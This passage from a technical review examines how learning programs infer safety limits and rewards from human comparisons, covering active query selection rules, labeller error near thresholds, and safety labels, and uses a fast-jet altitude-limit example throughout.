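Both parts were necessary. With only the altered trajectories, the network ranked safe and unsafe situations fairly well but classified everything in the test data as unsafe. With only the optimality conditions, it was too permissive in four of five tasks.

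When the form of the constraint was known except for one number, a simpler version of the method needed one demonstration per task. For a simulated running robot that had to stay above position −3, it estimated the limit as −2.98. For a four-legged robot with the same limit, it estimated −2.05, an error on the cautious side.

For constraints of unknown form, Zhang and colleagues tested the full method on five simulated robot tasks, using about 50,000 steps of demonstrations per task. They compared it with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also needs data from policies that may break the constraint. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 1,000, in which the resulting agents broke the true constraint. In the last column, the program used an approximate reward function learned from examples of the true reward.

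| Robot and constraint | ICSDICE | New method | New method, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, body speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Four-legged, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopping, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Running, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walking, body speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

The new method did better than ICSDICE on every task, but its agents still broke the constraint in up to 7 per cent of steps. The constraint came from safe data alone, but in this test both methods' agents also trained on data that included violations.

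If the limit is 50 but the pilot keeps a comfortable margin and never goes below 60, the program will tend to wrongly treat 55 as forbidden. The demonstrations also don't reveal the limit if the pilot would gain nothing by crossing it.

The biggest obstacle to using the method alongside comparisons is that it needs a known reward function, and people use comparisons because they can't write that function down. Violations rose on all five tasks when the program used a learned reward instead. Training the learned reward to match the slope of the true reward as well as its value reduced violations, but comparisons don't provide that slope directly.

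## Can active querying find distinctions that passive data misses?

Suppose that five of the 200 flights in a fast-jet run settle close to the ideal distance of 20. Those five flights form ten of the 19,900 possible pairs. If the program picks 1,000 pairs at random, it has a 60 per cent chance of picking none of the ten, in which case the labeller never says which of the close flights is best. A program that chose its pairs could ask about all ten using 1 per cent of its 1,000 queries. But it doesn't have the true reward function, so it has to work out from earlier answers which pairs are worth asking about.

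### How to score a pair

An active querying program usually keeps a set of candidate reward functions that fit the answers so far. It scores each available pair by how much the answer would help to choose between the candidates, asks about the highest-scoring pair, updates the candidates, and repeats. Researchers calculate this score in several ways.

Suppose a program is trying to learn a minimum altitude, and ten cut-offs (10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100) are equally likely. As in the binary search, each pair consists of a test flight at a chosen altitude and a reference flight that stays high. A test flight at 55 splits the candidates evenly, because the labeller will prefer the test flight if the cut-off is 50 or lower and the reference flight if it is 60 or higher.

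Volume removal scores a pair by the share of candidates that the labeller's answer would eliminate. (With continuous weights instead of a list, the candidates fill a region of space, hence "volume".) Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, credit the rule to a 2017 paper by Sadigh, Dragan, Sastry and Seshia. The program can't control which answer it gets, so it calculates the score from the less helpful one. The test flight at 55 eliminates five candidates whatever the labeller says, so it scores one half. A test flight at 95 would eliminate nine if the labeller preferred the reference flight, but only one otherwise, so it scores one tenth. If labellers can make mistakes, the program lowers the probability of the contradicted candidates instead of eliminating them, and the score is the share of probability removed.

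Christiano and colleagues used a rule called disagreement, which picks the pair on which the predictions of several reward networks vary most. If "test flight" is coded as 1 and "reference flight" as 0, the variance of the ten predictions is 0.25 for the test at 55 and 0.09 for the test at 95. A related rule picks the pair whose answer is hardest to predict, measured by entropy in bits.

Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function. For $M$ equally likely candidates, it is

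$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

where $p_m$ is the probability that candidate $m$ gives to the answer "test flight", $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities, and $H$ is the same entropy function that gave the minimum number of answers for a noisy search. The first term measures how uncertain the answer is. The second measures how uncertain it would remain if the program already had the right reward function, because labellers make mistakes.

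If the labeller never makes a mistake, the second term is 0 and the pair with the test flight at 55 yields 1 bit. If 10 per cent of answers are wrong, every candidate gives a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, the second term is 0.47, and the same pair yields 0.53 bits. A pair of flights that both stay above 100 yields no information about the cut-off, because all ten candidates give the same probability for each answer.

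| Pair, with 10% of answers wrong | Volume removal | Disagreement | Entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test flight at 55 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Test flight at 95 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Both flights above 100, one clearly better | 0.10 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Two identical flights | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last row shows a flaw in two of the rules, volume removal and entropy. When the two flights are identical, the labeller can only guess, so every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half. Either answer therefore halves the probability of every candidate. That removes half of the total, the most that volume removal can guarantee, but it leaves the candidates in the same proportions as before. Entropy also gives this useless question the top score, because the answer is as unpredictable as possible. Information gain subtracts the uncertainty that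 comes from the labeller's guessing, so it gives the question a score of zero.

Disagreement gives identical flights a score of 0, but it doesn't account for how confident the candidates are. If five candidates gave "test flight" a probability of 0.51 and the other five gave it 0.49, the variance of their predicted answers would still be 0.25, even though the information gain would be about 0.0003 bits.

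For a single unknown cut-off, choosing queries by information gain means testing the altitude that splits the remaining probability most evenly, which amounts to the noisy binary search. Information gain is more useful when the reward depends on many features at once and nobody can say in advance which altitude or distance to test.

### Eight outcomes and 30 simulated users

Park and Collins work on devices that assist movement, such as exoskeletons. The user tries a control setting for about two minutes, sensors measure outcomes such as the user's energy use, and the user says whether the setting was better than the previous one. At two minutes per answer, a thousand comparisons would take more than 33 hours. The method has been tested only on simulated users.

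The program has to learn both which outcomes the user prefers and which outcomes each setting produces. Because it can choose only the settings, it can't simply request the most informative pair of outcomes. The theory of binary search assumed a simulator that could produce any flight on demand, but these users' bodies can't produce any desired outcome on demand.

Park and Collins call their selection rule boundary lookahead. It begins by drawing 4,000 possible settings at random. From these it picks the 32 for which the user's preference over the previous setting is most in doubt and for which more trials could reduce the doubt. These 32 settings mark out the boundary between what the user would prefer to the last setting and what the user would not. The program then makes a shortlist of up to 24 settings to try next, and for each of them it works through both possible answers, updates its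 models accordingly, and recalculates the average uncertainty over the 32. The score of a setting is

$$U - \sum_{y} P(y)\,U_y$$

where $U$ is the average information gain still available from the 32 settings now, $P(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, and $U_y$ is what would remain available after that answer. A comparison scores well if it would settle many other comparisons. Plain information gain looks only at the comparison itself.

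The researchers simulated 30 users, each with eight adjustable control settings and eight outcomes. The reward ranged from 0 to 1 and varied smoothly but nonlinearly with the outcomes. The users answered wrongly 24 per cent of the time when two rewards differed by 0.02, 8 per cent at a difference of 0.04, and 0.2 per cent at 0.08. The researchers tested the learned reward functions on new pairs at four equally weighted levels of difficulty, with reward differences of 0.02–0.04, 0.04–0.08, 0.08–0.16 and above 0.16.

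| How the program chose | Comparisons needed to get 90% of test pairs right |
|---|---|
| At random | 958 |
| Information gain | 563 |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 |

Compared with random choice, boundary lookahead would save a real user about 18 hours. But the number of comparisons needed depends heavily on how small a reward difference the test includes. On pairs with a reward difference of at least 0.08, boundary lookahead needed only about 50 comparisons, so most of the 413 were for distinguishing outcomes that the user valued almost equally. Its advantage over random choice was also largest for those small differences. For the smallest differences, from 0.02 to 0.04, Park and Collins could not reliably estimate the number of comparisons needed to reach 10 per cent error, and they left that level out of their comparison of counts.

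This supports the suggestion that active querying could have found the ideal distance that the fast-jet tree missed, because finding that distance also required a fine distinction in a reward that changes gradually. The support is by analogy, since the tasks and the kinds of reward function were different.

Surprisingly, information gain did worse than random choice on the easiest pairs. It saved comparisons when there were few outcomes, but the saving shrank as the number of outcomes grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more comparisons than random choice. Park and Collins think this is because many outcomes leave large regions with hardly any data, where the candidates extrapolate in different directions. Information gain is high in these regions, even if a comparison there reveals little about anything else. In the chase, for example, the candidates might disagree strongly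 about steep banking at very long range, and a program could use many comparisons on flights that no good agent would produce. The fast-jet experiment might have been vulnerable to this because it had 30 features.

The learned reward function had to be flexible enough to benefit from boundary lookahead. With pairs chosen this way, a linear function stopped improving before its error fell to 10 per cent, while a nonlinear one kept improving. Hiding an outcome the user cared about raised the error sharply, but adding outcomes the user didn't care about raised it only modestly.

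After 1,000 comparisons, the program used what it had learned to choose a final setting. When every setting was available, information gain and boundary lookahead led to about equally good choices. The researchers then restricted four of the eight controls to part of their range, in 210 different ways, as a designer might do for safety. Under these restrictions, boundary lookahead's choices came closest to the best possible ones. A reward function that is accurate only near the original best setting is less useful when that setting is no longer allowed.

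### Why smooth rewards are a different problem

None of these simulated users had a hard threshold. Park and Collins justify smooth rewards by arguing that similar outcomes should usually have similar values, "absent discrete contextual switches or hidden thresholds". A minimum altitude is one of these exceptions. They also tried three other families of simulated users, including one with rougher variation but none with jumps in the reward, and the error after 1,000 comparisons stayed between about 6 and 8 per cent.

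The program is built on the same assumption. Its starting model treats the reward as a smooth curve, with a fixed setting for how quickly the curve can bend. If altitude were one of its outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 500, the expected difference between the rewards at 49 and 51 would be about 0.6 per cent of the reward's typical variation. The model would make an abrupt drop between them so improbable that it would take a great many answers for its estimate to show even a steep slope there.

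In a smooth problem, the pairs that are hard for the program to predict are mostly the ones that are hard for the labeller to answer, because the two options are nearly equal. At a hard threshold, a pair can be hard for the program to predict but easy for the labeller to answer. An oracle easily chooses between a flight that dips to 49 and one that dips to 51, since 100 points separate them. A program that assumes smoothness predicts a near tie, and so do all its candidates, so it calculates an information gain close to 0, much as it does for the two identical flights in the table. The program is therefore unlikely to request this comparison, even though the answer would reveal the limit.

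### Which rules beat random choice?

When a neural network represents the reward, the program can't list all the candidates, so it works with a sample. The distinctions it can detect depend on the sample's size and variety. Suppose one candidate in ten contains a particular distinction. Five randomly sampled candidates will all lack it 59 per cent of the time, and the program will then score the relevant pairs at 0. With 100 samples, the chance of missing it is negligible.

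*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compares five ways of producing such samples. An ensemble trains five separate networks. Dropout trains one network and makes variants by switching off random parts of it. The Laplace method draws variants from a bell curve centred on the best-fitting network. Last-layer sampling keeps most of the network fixed and samples many versions of its final layer. The paper's own method lets the network vary only along 200 combinations of its weights (the "subspace" of the title), so updating the whole range of plausible networks after every answer takes little computation.

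The experiments used 12 datasets of simulated behaviour, covering running, hopping and walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and movement through mazes. For each dataset, after eight initial comparisons, the program chose 60 from a pool of 150,000 pairs. An oracle gave the answers, 5 to 15 per cent of which were wrong. The table shows how much choosing comparisons by information gain improved the score over choosing them at random. The score reflects how probable the learned reward function made the answers to new comparisons, averaged over the run. The p-value is the chance of seeing at least that much improvement if there were no real advantage.

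| How the program samples candidates | Change in score from using information gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Subspace | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Information gain clearly beat random choice for three of the five methods. It did not for dropout, and for the subspace method the improvement was too small to rule out chance. These tests pool all 12 datasets, so they don't show which kinds of task benefited.

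Disagreement and entropy did worse than information gain. Neither rule improved on random choice when used with the subspace method and last-layer sampling, the combination that gave the best results overall. Zhou and Biyik rank information gain first, disagreement second and entropy last, as one would expect if the entropy rule wastes comparisons on pairs whose answers are close to random.

How the program represented its uncertainty often mattered more than how it chose pairs to compare. When all the methods chose pairs by information gain, the subspace method scored 0.25 above dropout, 0.21 above Laplace and 0.05 above the ensemble. On these figures, the subspace method with random pairs would score about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with pairs chosen by information gain. The subspace method also remained ahead when all five methods used five samples, so its larger number of samples does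 not explain the whole difference.

The differences had little effect on behaviour. Agents trained on the reward functions from all five methods performed about equally well, at or slightly below the level of agents trained on the true reward. As in the fast-jet experiment, though, average performance is a poor measure of rare violations, and so is an average over randomly chosen test pairs. When the researchers replaced the oracle with answers from a crowd of people with differing preferences, none of the five methods predicted the answers well.

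### Directing questions at what the teacher neglected

The programs described so far used only comparisons to identify what was in doubt. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) also uses a person's earlier demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee may take care to avoid a laptop but pay little attention to the distance from a person nearby. Merker and colleagues had previously developed a way to sort features, such as distance from the person, into those demonstrated well, those demonstrated poorly and those irrelevant to the task.

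Standard active querying starts from everything it inferred from the demonstrations, including wrong estimates for the poorly taught features. It then uses the first few comparisons to correct those errors. The new method keeps the estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the poorly taught ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. It then chooses comparisons by ordinary information gain. Because the remaining candidates differ mainly in how they treat the poorly taught features, the method automatically picks pairs of trajectories that differ in those features.

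The researchers tested this with a simulated arm that carried a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. They measured the true reward of the 20 new trajectories that the learned reward function ranked highest. After five comparisons, the new method did 13.0 per cent better on average than standard active querying, and after ten it did 11.3 per cent better. The largest advantage, 30.8 per cent after four comparisons, came when the demonstrations had reflected neither the distance to the person nor the direction in which the utensil pointed.

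The advantage shrank when the program misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected, because it discarded good information and needed extra comparisons to recover it. For an altitude limit, misclassifying altitude as irrelevant would probably be worse. The program would start with almost all its probability on a weight of zero for altitude, so it would probably choose few pairs that differed in altitude.

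Merker and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people compared simulated trajectories of the coffee task. In half of the conditions, a short explanation named the feature the robot was unsure about and asked the participant to concentrate on it. After ten comparisons, the new starting point and the explanations each improved the learned reward function, and the two together improved it most. This is encouraging because the labellers were real people, but the researchers gave the program the correct diagnosis, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when the program has to make its own diagnosis.

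In the simulations, when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few comparisons and then declined. A labeller who looks at only one feature shows what is better in that respect, but not how much the feature matters compared with the others, and the program gave it more and more weight at their expense. For the jet, answers about altitude alone could help to locate a limit of 50, but not to determine how many units of distance a low step is worth.

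The reward in all these tests was linear in its features and had no cut-off, so the program learned only how much each feature mattered.

### Random choice in language models

The case for active querying looks weaker in work on language models. In online direct preference optimisation, a language model trains directly on comparisons between its responses and keeps generating new responses as it learns. Muldrew and colleagues (2024) and Kveton and colleagues (2025) proposed actively choosing which responses to compare. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Other AI models both labelled the comparisons and judged the results.

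The active rule first picked the prompts for which the model's responses were most uncertain. From the responses to those prompts, it then picked the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, which measures how strongly the model already favours one response over the other. The researchers recorded how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before this training.

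Active selection gave no consistent improvement over random pairs. In training for harmlessness with Skywork, a strong reward model, as the judge, two of the three models did slightly better with random pairs and the third did slightly better with active selection. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, all three did better with random pairs. The difference was largest for the smallest model, which won 85 per cent of the time after training on random pairs and 66 per cent after active selection.

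Active selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random choice. The extra computing time is hard to justify when another AI model gives the answers, because labels are then easy to get. But in Park and Collins' setting, each trial took two minutes and boundary lookahead needed only about one second of computing per trial, so even a small saving in trials would justify it.

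Active selection did help in one respect, by preventing some collapses in ability. With random pairs, the two-billion-parameter Gemma model's scores on standard ability tests fell by an average of about 10 percentage points under one judge and 12 under another, though the loss varied greatly between runs. With active selection, its scores hardly changed. A three-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar pattern under one judge. Preference scores could hide such a collapse. In one case, the Gemma model ended up giving empty responses to all 16 prompts in a sample, even as the share of comparisons it won rose above 70 per cent.

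Oh and colleagues suggest that these models already have so much relevant knowledge from their original training that random responses are informative enough. The robot programs started with much less, so well-chosen questions could help them more. That would explain the different results, but nobody has tested it by running the same selection rule in both settings.

The selection rule may be just as important. When the difference in implied reward is large, the model can already predict the preference confidently, as with the two high flights in the table, where one was clearly better. Information gain instead favours pairs on which plausible reward functions make conflicting predictions, and boundary lookahead concentrates on preferences that are still unresolved. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether active querying can find fine distinctions. The researchers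 tried only this one active rule, and they note that rules that seek variety might behave differently.

### When the program never asks the right question

Active querying can miss a distinction that none of the program's candidate rewards includes. Suppose a program assumes that reward is linear in altitude and has two equally likely candidates, one in which altitude doesn't matter and one in which each unit of altitude is worth 5 points per step. The labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model with a temperature of 50. Comparing single steps at altitudes 49 and 51 would yield about 0.002 bits, because the candidates predict a difference of either 0 or 10 points. Comparing steps at 100 and 200 would yield 0.31 bits, because they predict a difference of either 0 or 500. The program will choose the wider comparison, which is better for measuring a slope. But if the true reward has no slope, only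 a threshold between 49 and 51, this choice steers the program away from the threshold. A program that picked pairs at random would at least compare 49 with 51 occasionally.

Other informative pairs are unavailable. A program that chooses from recorded trajectories can only compare situations they contain. One that can request new trajectories may still be unable to predict which controls will produce the trajectory it needs. Park and Collins designed boundary lookahead to address this by using some trials to improve outcome predictions instead of directly answering a question about preferences.

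Safety also restricts querying on real machines. Merker and colleagues showed participants simulated trajectories because it is unsafe for a robot to carry out arbitrary movements. A filter could block the dangerous ones, but then people would see only acceptable behaviour. Merker and colleagues cite research that found that reward models trained on such data overvalue behaviour that people reject.

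The hardest failure to notice occurs when none of the candidates has the true threshold. For example, the true limit might be 130 when the candidates are the same ten cut-offs from 10 to 100. The labeller rejects the test flights at 55, 75, 85 and 95. Each answer fits the cut-off at 100, so the program assigns more and more probability to that cut-off. A test flight at 115 would expose the mistake, because the labeller would reject it too. But all ten candidates predict that 115 is acceptable, so the pair has an information gain of 0 and the program never selects it. The agent can then fly at 110 with no penalty in its learned reward.

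Passive data would have an advantage here. If the program drew its test altitudes at random between 0 and 200, about one in seven would fall between 100 and 130 and produce an answer that every candidate had predicted wrongly. Boundary lookahead includes four random settings in its shortlist, but it ranks them by the same score as the rest, so a setting on which all the candidates agree is still unlikely to be chosen.

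A simple precaution is to reserve some comparisons for pairs chosen at random, whatever their scores. If 2 per cent of flights cross the limit and the program reserves 100 of its 1,000 comparisons for random pairs, about four of those will be between a flight that crossed the limit and one that didn't. The fast-jet program would prune a rule supported by only four answers. But if those answers contradict every candidate, the designer has a reason to add candidates with an altitude limit, and the program can use the remaining comparisons to locate that limit.

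## How reliably do people answer comparisons near a threshold?

If one jet dips to 49 and another to 51, a person watching the replays may not see which one went below 50. The Bradley-Terry model still predicts an easy choice between the two flights, because the penalty puts their returns 100 points apart.

The model describes people who notice every difference between the options but hesitate when the options have similar value, so it doesn't cover people who fail to notice a difference they care a great deal about.

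Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulate both kinds of error. In one version, the wrong answers fall on pairs to which the learned reward function gives nearly equal returns. In another, they become more likely as the trajectories themselves become more alike. One formula for the chance of a wrong answer is

$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{1}{D^2}\right)$$

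where $D$ is the distance between the two trajectories' features. If two flights differ only in one step, at altitudes 49 and 51, the labeller is wrong 25 per cent of the time. At 45 and 55, the figure is 1 per cent. The Bradley-Terry model makes these two pairs equally easy, since the penalty is 100 in both. The formula is a rough one, because it makes the labeller always wrong, instead of merely guessing, when the flights are less than one unit apart.

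### How a missed crossing misleads active querying

A person who misses a crossing will judge the flights by everything else, which in a binary search favours the test flight by design.

Suppose the true limit is 50 and the test flight spends one step at 49, with an advantage of 50 points on distance. A labeller with a temperature of 36 who sees the altitudes correctly picks the reference flight 80 per cent of the time. A labeller with the same temperature who notices only one crossing in ten picks the test flight 74 per cent of the time. If the program assumes that the labeller notices every crossing, it treats each choice of the test flight as four-to-one evidence that 49 is high enough. After ten answers, seven of them for the test flight, it calculates odds of 256 to 1 in favour of that false conclusion.

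More repetitions raise the program's confidence without making its estimate more accurate. The search will settle near the altitude at which the labeller notices half of the crossings, so if that altitude is 44, the learned limit will be about 44. This error is in the dangerous direction. The answers also carry very little information, about 0.004 bits each instead of the 0.28 that the program assumes.

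A designer could have the program's model of the labeller account for missed crossings. The program would then calculate a low information gain for a single step at 49 and prefer flights that go lower or stay low for longer, because people are more likely to notice those crossings. It could still locate the limit only about as precisely as people can see whether a flight has crossed it.

### One annotator and 1,000 drone clips

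For *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, one person compared pairs of simulated drone flight clips, each 1.25 seconds long. The annotator could choose one clip, call a tie, or answer "I can't tell", in which case the program replaced the pair. It showed 1,064 pairs to collect 1,000 usable answers, and labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The program picked some pairs at random and others because its five reward networks made different predictions about them.

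The researchers also trained agents on 1,000 synthetic comparisons, which an oracle answered using their hand-written reward function. Agents trained with their new method earned 382 points by that function, or 88.4 per cent of the 432 points earned by agents trained on the function directly. An older method reached 55.2 per cent. These figures are averages of three runs, which varied widely.

The agent that learned from the human comparisons has no such score, because the researchers didn't assume that their function measured what the annotator wanted. Instead, the annotator chose the final version of that agent. The agents trained on synthetic comparisons also flew the powerloop on the real drone, so both kinds of answer were good enough for this manoeuvre, but the results don't show which was better. Another agent learned a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons alone.

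The annotator agreed with the hand-written function 60.7 per cent of the time, not far above the roughly 50 per cent expected by chance. The annotator had also written the function, so a misunderstanding of the task can't explain the disagreement. The researchers think the function leaves out qualities such as smoothness, timing and visual impression.

That is plausible, but some of the gap may come from what the annotator could see. The function penalises rapid changes in the control commands, which aren't directly visible in a clip. The researchers acknowledge that people can judge the shape of a path but not its energy use or rotation rates, and that their judgement depends on the viewpoint. A camera above a jet, for example, would hide its altitude almost completely.

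Showing the annotator some pairs twice would help separate these explanations. If the function were exactly right and the annotator made independent mistakes on 39.3 per cent of pairs, the two answers to a repeated pair would match only about 52 per cent of the time. If they matched 90 per cent of the time, random mistakes could explain little of the disagreement, although mistakes the annotator makes consistently could still explain some of it. The study reports no such check. It also can't show from one annotator whether other people share the same taste, which the researchers leave to future work. The hand-written function has no abrupt drop, so the 60.7 per cent agreement is little evidence of how well people detect a crossed limit.

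### Consistency and the size of the difference

Few studies measure how people's consistency falls as two options become more alike. *CLARIFY* (2025) used a suitable design, in which people compared 1.5-second clips of a simulated robot, with 20 pairs at each size of reward difference. But the labellers were the paper's authors, who knew the tasks well, and 20 answers are too few for a precise estimate. A labeller whose true accuracy is 80 per cent will usually get between 13 and 19 right. Measuring that accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 answers.

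For a safety limit, an experiment would also have to vary the gap in altitude while keeping the penalty the same. Varying the reward difference would not do this, because a single step at 49 instead of 51 changes the return by as much as one at 10 instead of 90.

In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave feedback in real time while they watched an agent, instead of comparing pairs. For each task, the researchers took eight stretches of behaviour and matched each with the most similar stretch at least 100 time steps away. Nearly identical stretches received very different feedback. These examples don't give an error rate, and people may be more consistent when they see two clips side by side.

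*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) is closer to the question of safety limits. Its annotators judged whether a planned driving path added a threat that an expert driver's path did not. Two researchers who were new to the task gave noisier labels at first, especially in ambiguous cases that called for a strict worst-case judgement. The team used worked examples to teach them when to count a plausible future risk and when to abstain. Each label took only about 5.3 seconds, but people still disagreed about unclear lanes and clearances.

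They also disagreed because some drivers are more cautious than others, and better eyesight wouldn't change that. Suppose a third of pilots put the minimum altitude at 40, a third at 50 and a third at 60. They will disagree about altitudes between 40 and 60 even if each pilot is consistent. A program that fits one reward function to all the answers can't distinguish this disagreement from carelessness.

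### How researchers simulated human error

Most of the evidence about wrong answers comes from programs designed to make mistakes. Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019) give an early aviation example in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*. They wanted realistic simulated air taxi landings for safety tests, but no air taxis were in service to provide data, so they showed an expert two sets of landings and asked which looked more realistic.

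The program had to learn three weights, for acceleration, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) and speed near the ground. The weights had to add up to one, so only two numbers were unknown. The researchers tried two ways of choosing questions. One picked two sets of weights that were both probable but far apart. The other, probabilistic Q-Eval, looked for a question that would divide the remaining possibilities about equally. Both came close to the true weights after about 40 questions, and the first got there faster once the researchers had tuned it. They estimated that an expert could answer that many questions in 15 minutes, but the answers in these tests came from a known reward function.

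Katz and colleagues then made some answers wrong at random. With 10 per cent wrong, the results hardly changed. With 20 per cent wrong, learning was slower, but the estimate was still close after about 40 questions. The fast-jet trees also tolerated this error rate. With 30 per cent wrong, the program no longer approached the true weights. The researchers considered random errors a harsh test, because a real expert would mostly err on similar pairs. That is reasonable for weights, which many different questions help to determine, but a limit depends on a few questions, and errors could be concentrated on those. The speed penalty applied only below 50 feet, but the researchers had set that height by hand, so the experiment didn't test this.

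In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) created a standard set of imperfect labellers. They tested two learning methods on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, changing one thing about the oracle at a time.

| Simulated labeller | Behaviour | Effect on the trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Reverses 10% of answers | Often poor performance |
| Bradley-Terry | Errs more when returns are close | Often poor performance |
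| Ties | Answers "equal" when returns are close | Fairly good, and better than the oracle on the four-legged robot |
| Skipping | Gives no answer when both clips are poor | Fairly good, and better than the oracle on the four-legged robot |
| Short-sighted | Gives less weight to earlier steps | Plotted without comment |

Making 10% of the answers wrong did more harm here than in the air-taxi simulation, probably because a neural network has far more than two numbers to learn. The short-sighted labeller gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it. In a 20-step flight, a penalty of 100 would count in full on the last step but as only 13.5 points on the first, so a small improvement in distance could outweigh an early dip below the limit.

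Programs can try to filter out wrong answers, but this works best when the errors are random. In Li, Kethireddy and Das's simulations, a leading filtering method performed significantly worse under some errors that depended on the trajectories' features, and methods without a filter did better in most settings. A filter might also discard correct answers when a limit rarely affects people's answers. For example, if the learned reward has no altitude penalty yet, the few answers that reveal one will look like mistakes.

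### Ties, skipped questions and an altimeter

An "equal" answer can mean that two flights are equally good or that the labeller saw no difference. The usual training method treats a tie as half a vote for each flight, which pulls their predicted returns together. If the labeller overlooked a dip to 49, the program learns from the tie not to penalise the dip. Removing the pair after a "can't tell" answer does less harm, so an interface should offer "equal" and "can't tell" as separate answers.

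People who can't abstain have to guess when they can't tell which option is better. Taranovic and colleagues collected 500 forced choices for each of two robot-arm tasks from ten people who didn't write the paper. One version of their method significantly outperformed every alternative on the door-opening task, so a robot can still learn a task from forced choices. But if someone misses a threshold crossing, their forced guess will tend to favour whichever flight looks better otherwise.

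Skipping can lose useful comparisons. *B-Pref*'s skipping labeller would compare a low flight with a good one but would skip a pair of low flights, although comparing low flights with each other helps to show whether five steps below the limit are worse than one. A tie doesn't necessarily mean the question was wasted. When Lee and colleagues chose pairs by disagreement or entropy for the four-legged robot, the labeller called more ties than with other selection rules, but the agents did better.

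Showing the labeller an instrument reading would help more directly with what is hard to see. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested a related idea with a delivery game on a grid. Participants learned how many points each event was worth and then compared short routes. Without a displayed score, they chose the higher-scoring route 48.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A second group saw each route's score, without instructions to use it, and chose the higher-scoring route 75.3 per cent of the time. Both figures exclude "can't tell" answers.

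People without the score may have answered carefully but judged by something else. In a later experiment in the same paper, untrained participants' answers matched the score 53.7 per cent of the time, but 68.8 per cent of the time they matched a measure that also counts a route's future prospects. A pilot might likewise prefer a climbing jet at 48 to a diving one at 52. A program that assumes the pilot judges only the recorded steps could then learn the limit imprecisely or put it in the wrong place.

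In a real task nobody has the true score to display, but a simulator can display altitude. A plain number would let a pilot apply a personal limit that the designer doesn't know, whereas a warning line at 50 would reveal the answer. Pilots would not always answer according to the number. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers could see each clip's return to help them judge close pairs, but in some pairs most of them preferred the clip with the lower return, because a clip with a high return can look clumsy or indirect.

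## Would other kinds of feedback recover a threshold with fewer questions?

A person who knows that a jet must stay above 50 can say so, and the designer can write that limit into the software as a constraint. Comparisons are then needed only for the rest of the task. Katz and colleagues similarly set the 50-foot height in their air-taxi model by hand. In the fast-jet run, stating the limit would have saved few answers, because only 49 of the 1,000 comparisons supported the altitude rule. But the rule would no longer have depended on four early flights that happened to go low, and nobody would have needed an unsafe flight to learn it.

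### Limits that people can't write down

Stating a rule directly works only if the person knows the number and the software measures the right quantity. Li and colleagues contrast simple bounds on one variable with people's limits on risky or uncomfortable driving, which are hard to quantify and depend partly on taste.

A limit can also depend on several features at once. Suppose a jet takes two steps to stop descending. At altitude 60 and falling by 20 units per step, it obeys the rule "stay above 50", but it can no longer avoid breaking it. A better rule is

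$$h - 2v \ge 50$$

where $h$ is the altitude and $v$ is the descent per step. At $v$ = 20, the jet has to be at 90 or higher. A pilot may recognise a dangerous descent at once without having any idea that the factor is 2. The designer could write the rule with the factor left blank and search for that one number, as the binary search did for an altitude. If nobody knows the form of the rule either, the program has to learn it from examples.

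### Safe or unsafe?

The most direct question is whether an example is acceptable. If the labeller calls a flight with a lowest point of 52 safe and one with a lowest point of 48 unsafe, and only altitude matters, the limit lies between them. Comparisons can't establish this because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the comparisons, so they leave the zero point unknown, while a safety label provides information about it.

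Labels also remove the need for carefully built pairs of flights in a binary search, although the search still takes six error-free answers.

The saving is larger with recorded flights. Labelling all 200 flights in the fast-jet run would take 200 answers instead of 1,000. A designer who is sure that altitude is the only issue could sort the flights by lowest point and find the boundary with eight labels, since it could fall in only 201 places. Neither method can narrow the gap between the highest unsafe flight and the lowest safe one.

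A label doesn't show why a flight was judged unsafe. If the low flights were also the fast ones, a speed limit fits the labels as well as an altitude limit. The label also doesn't show whether one low step is as bad as twenty. A labeller who overlooks a dip to 49 will still call the flight safe, but the question at least directs attention to safety, and a better distance to the other jet no longer counts in the flight's favour.

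### Labels and comparisons together

In *Safe RLHF* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback), Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of answer to train a language model. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

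The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward function. The harmlessness comparisons and the labels trained a cost model, which gives a response a higher number the more harmful it is. For a pair in which response $a$ is more harmful than response $b$, training minimises

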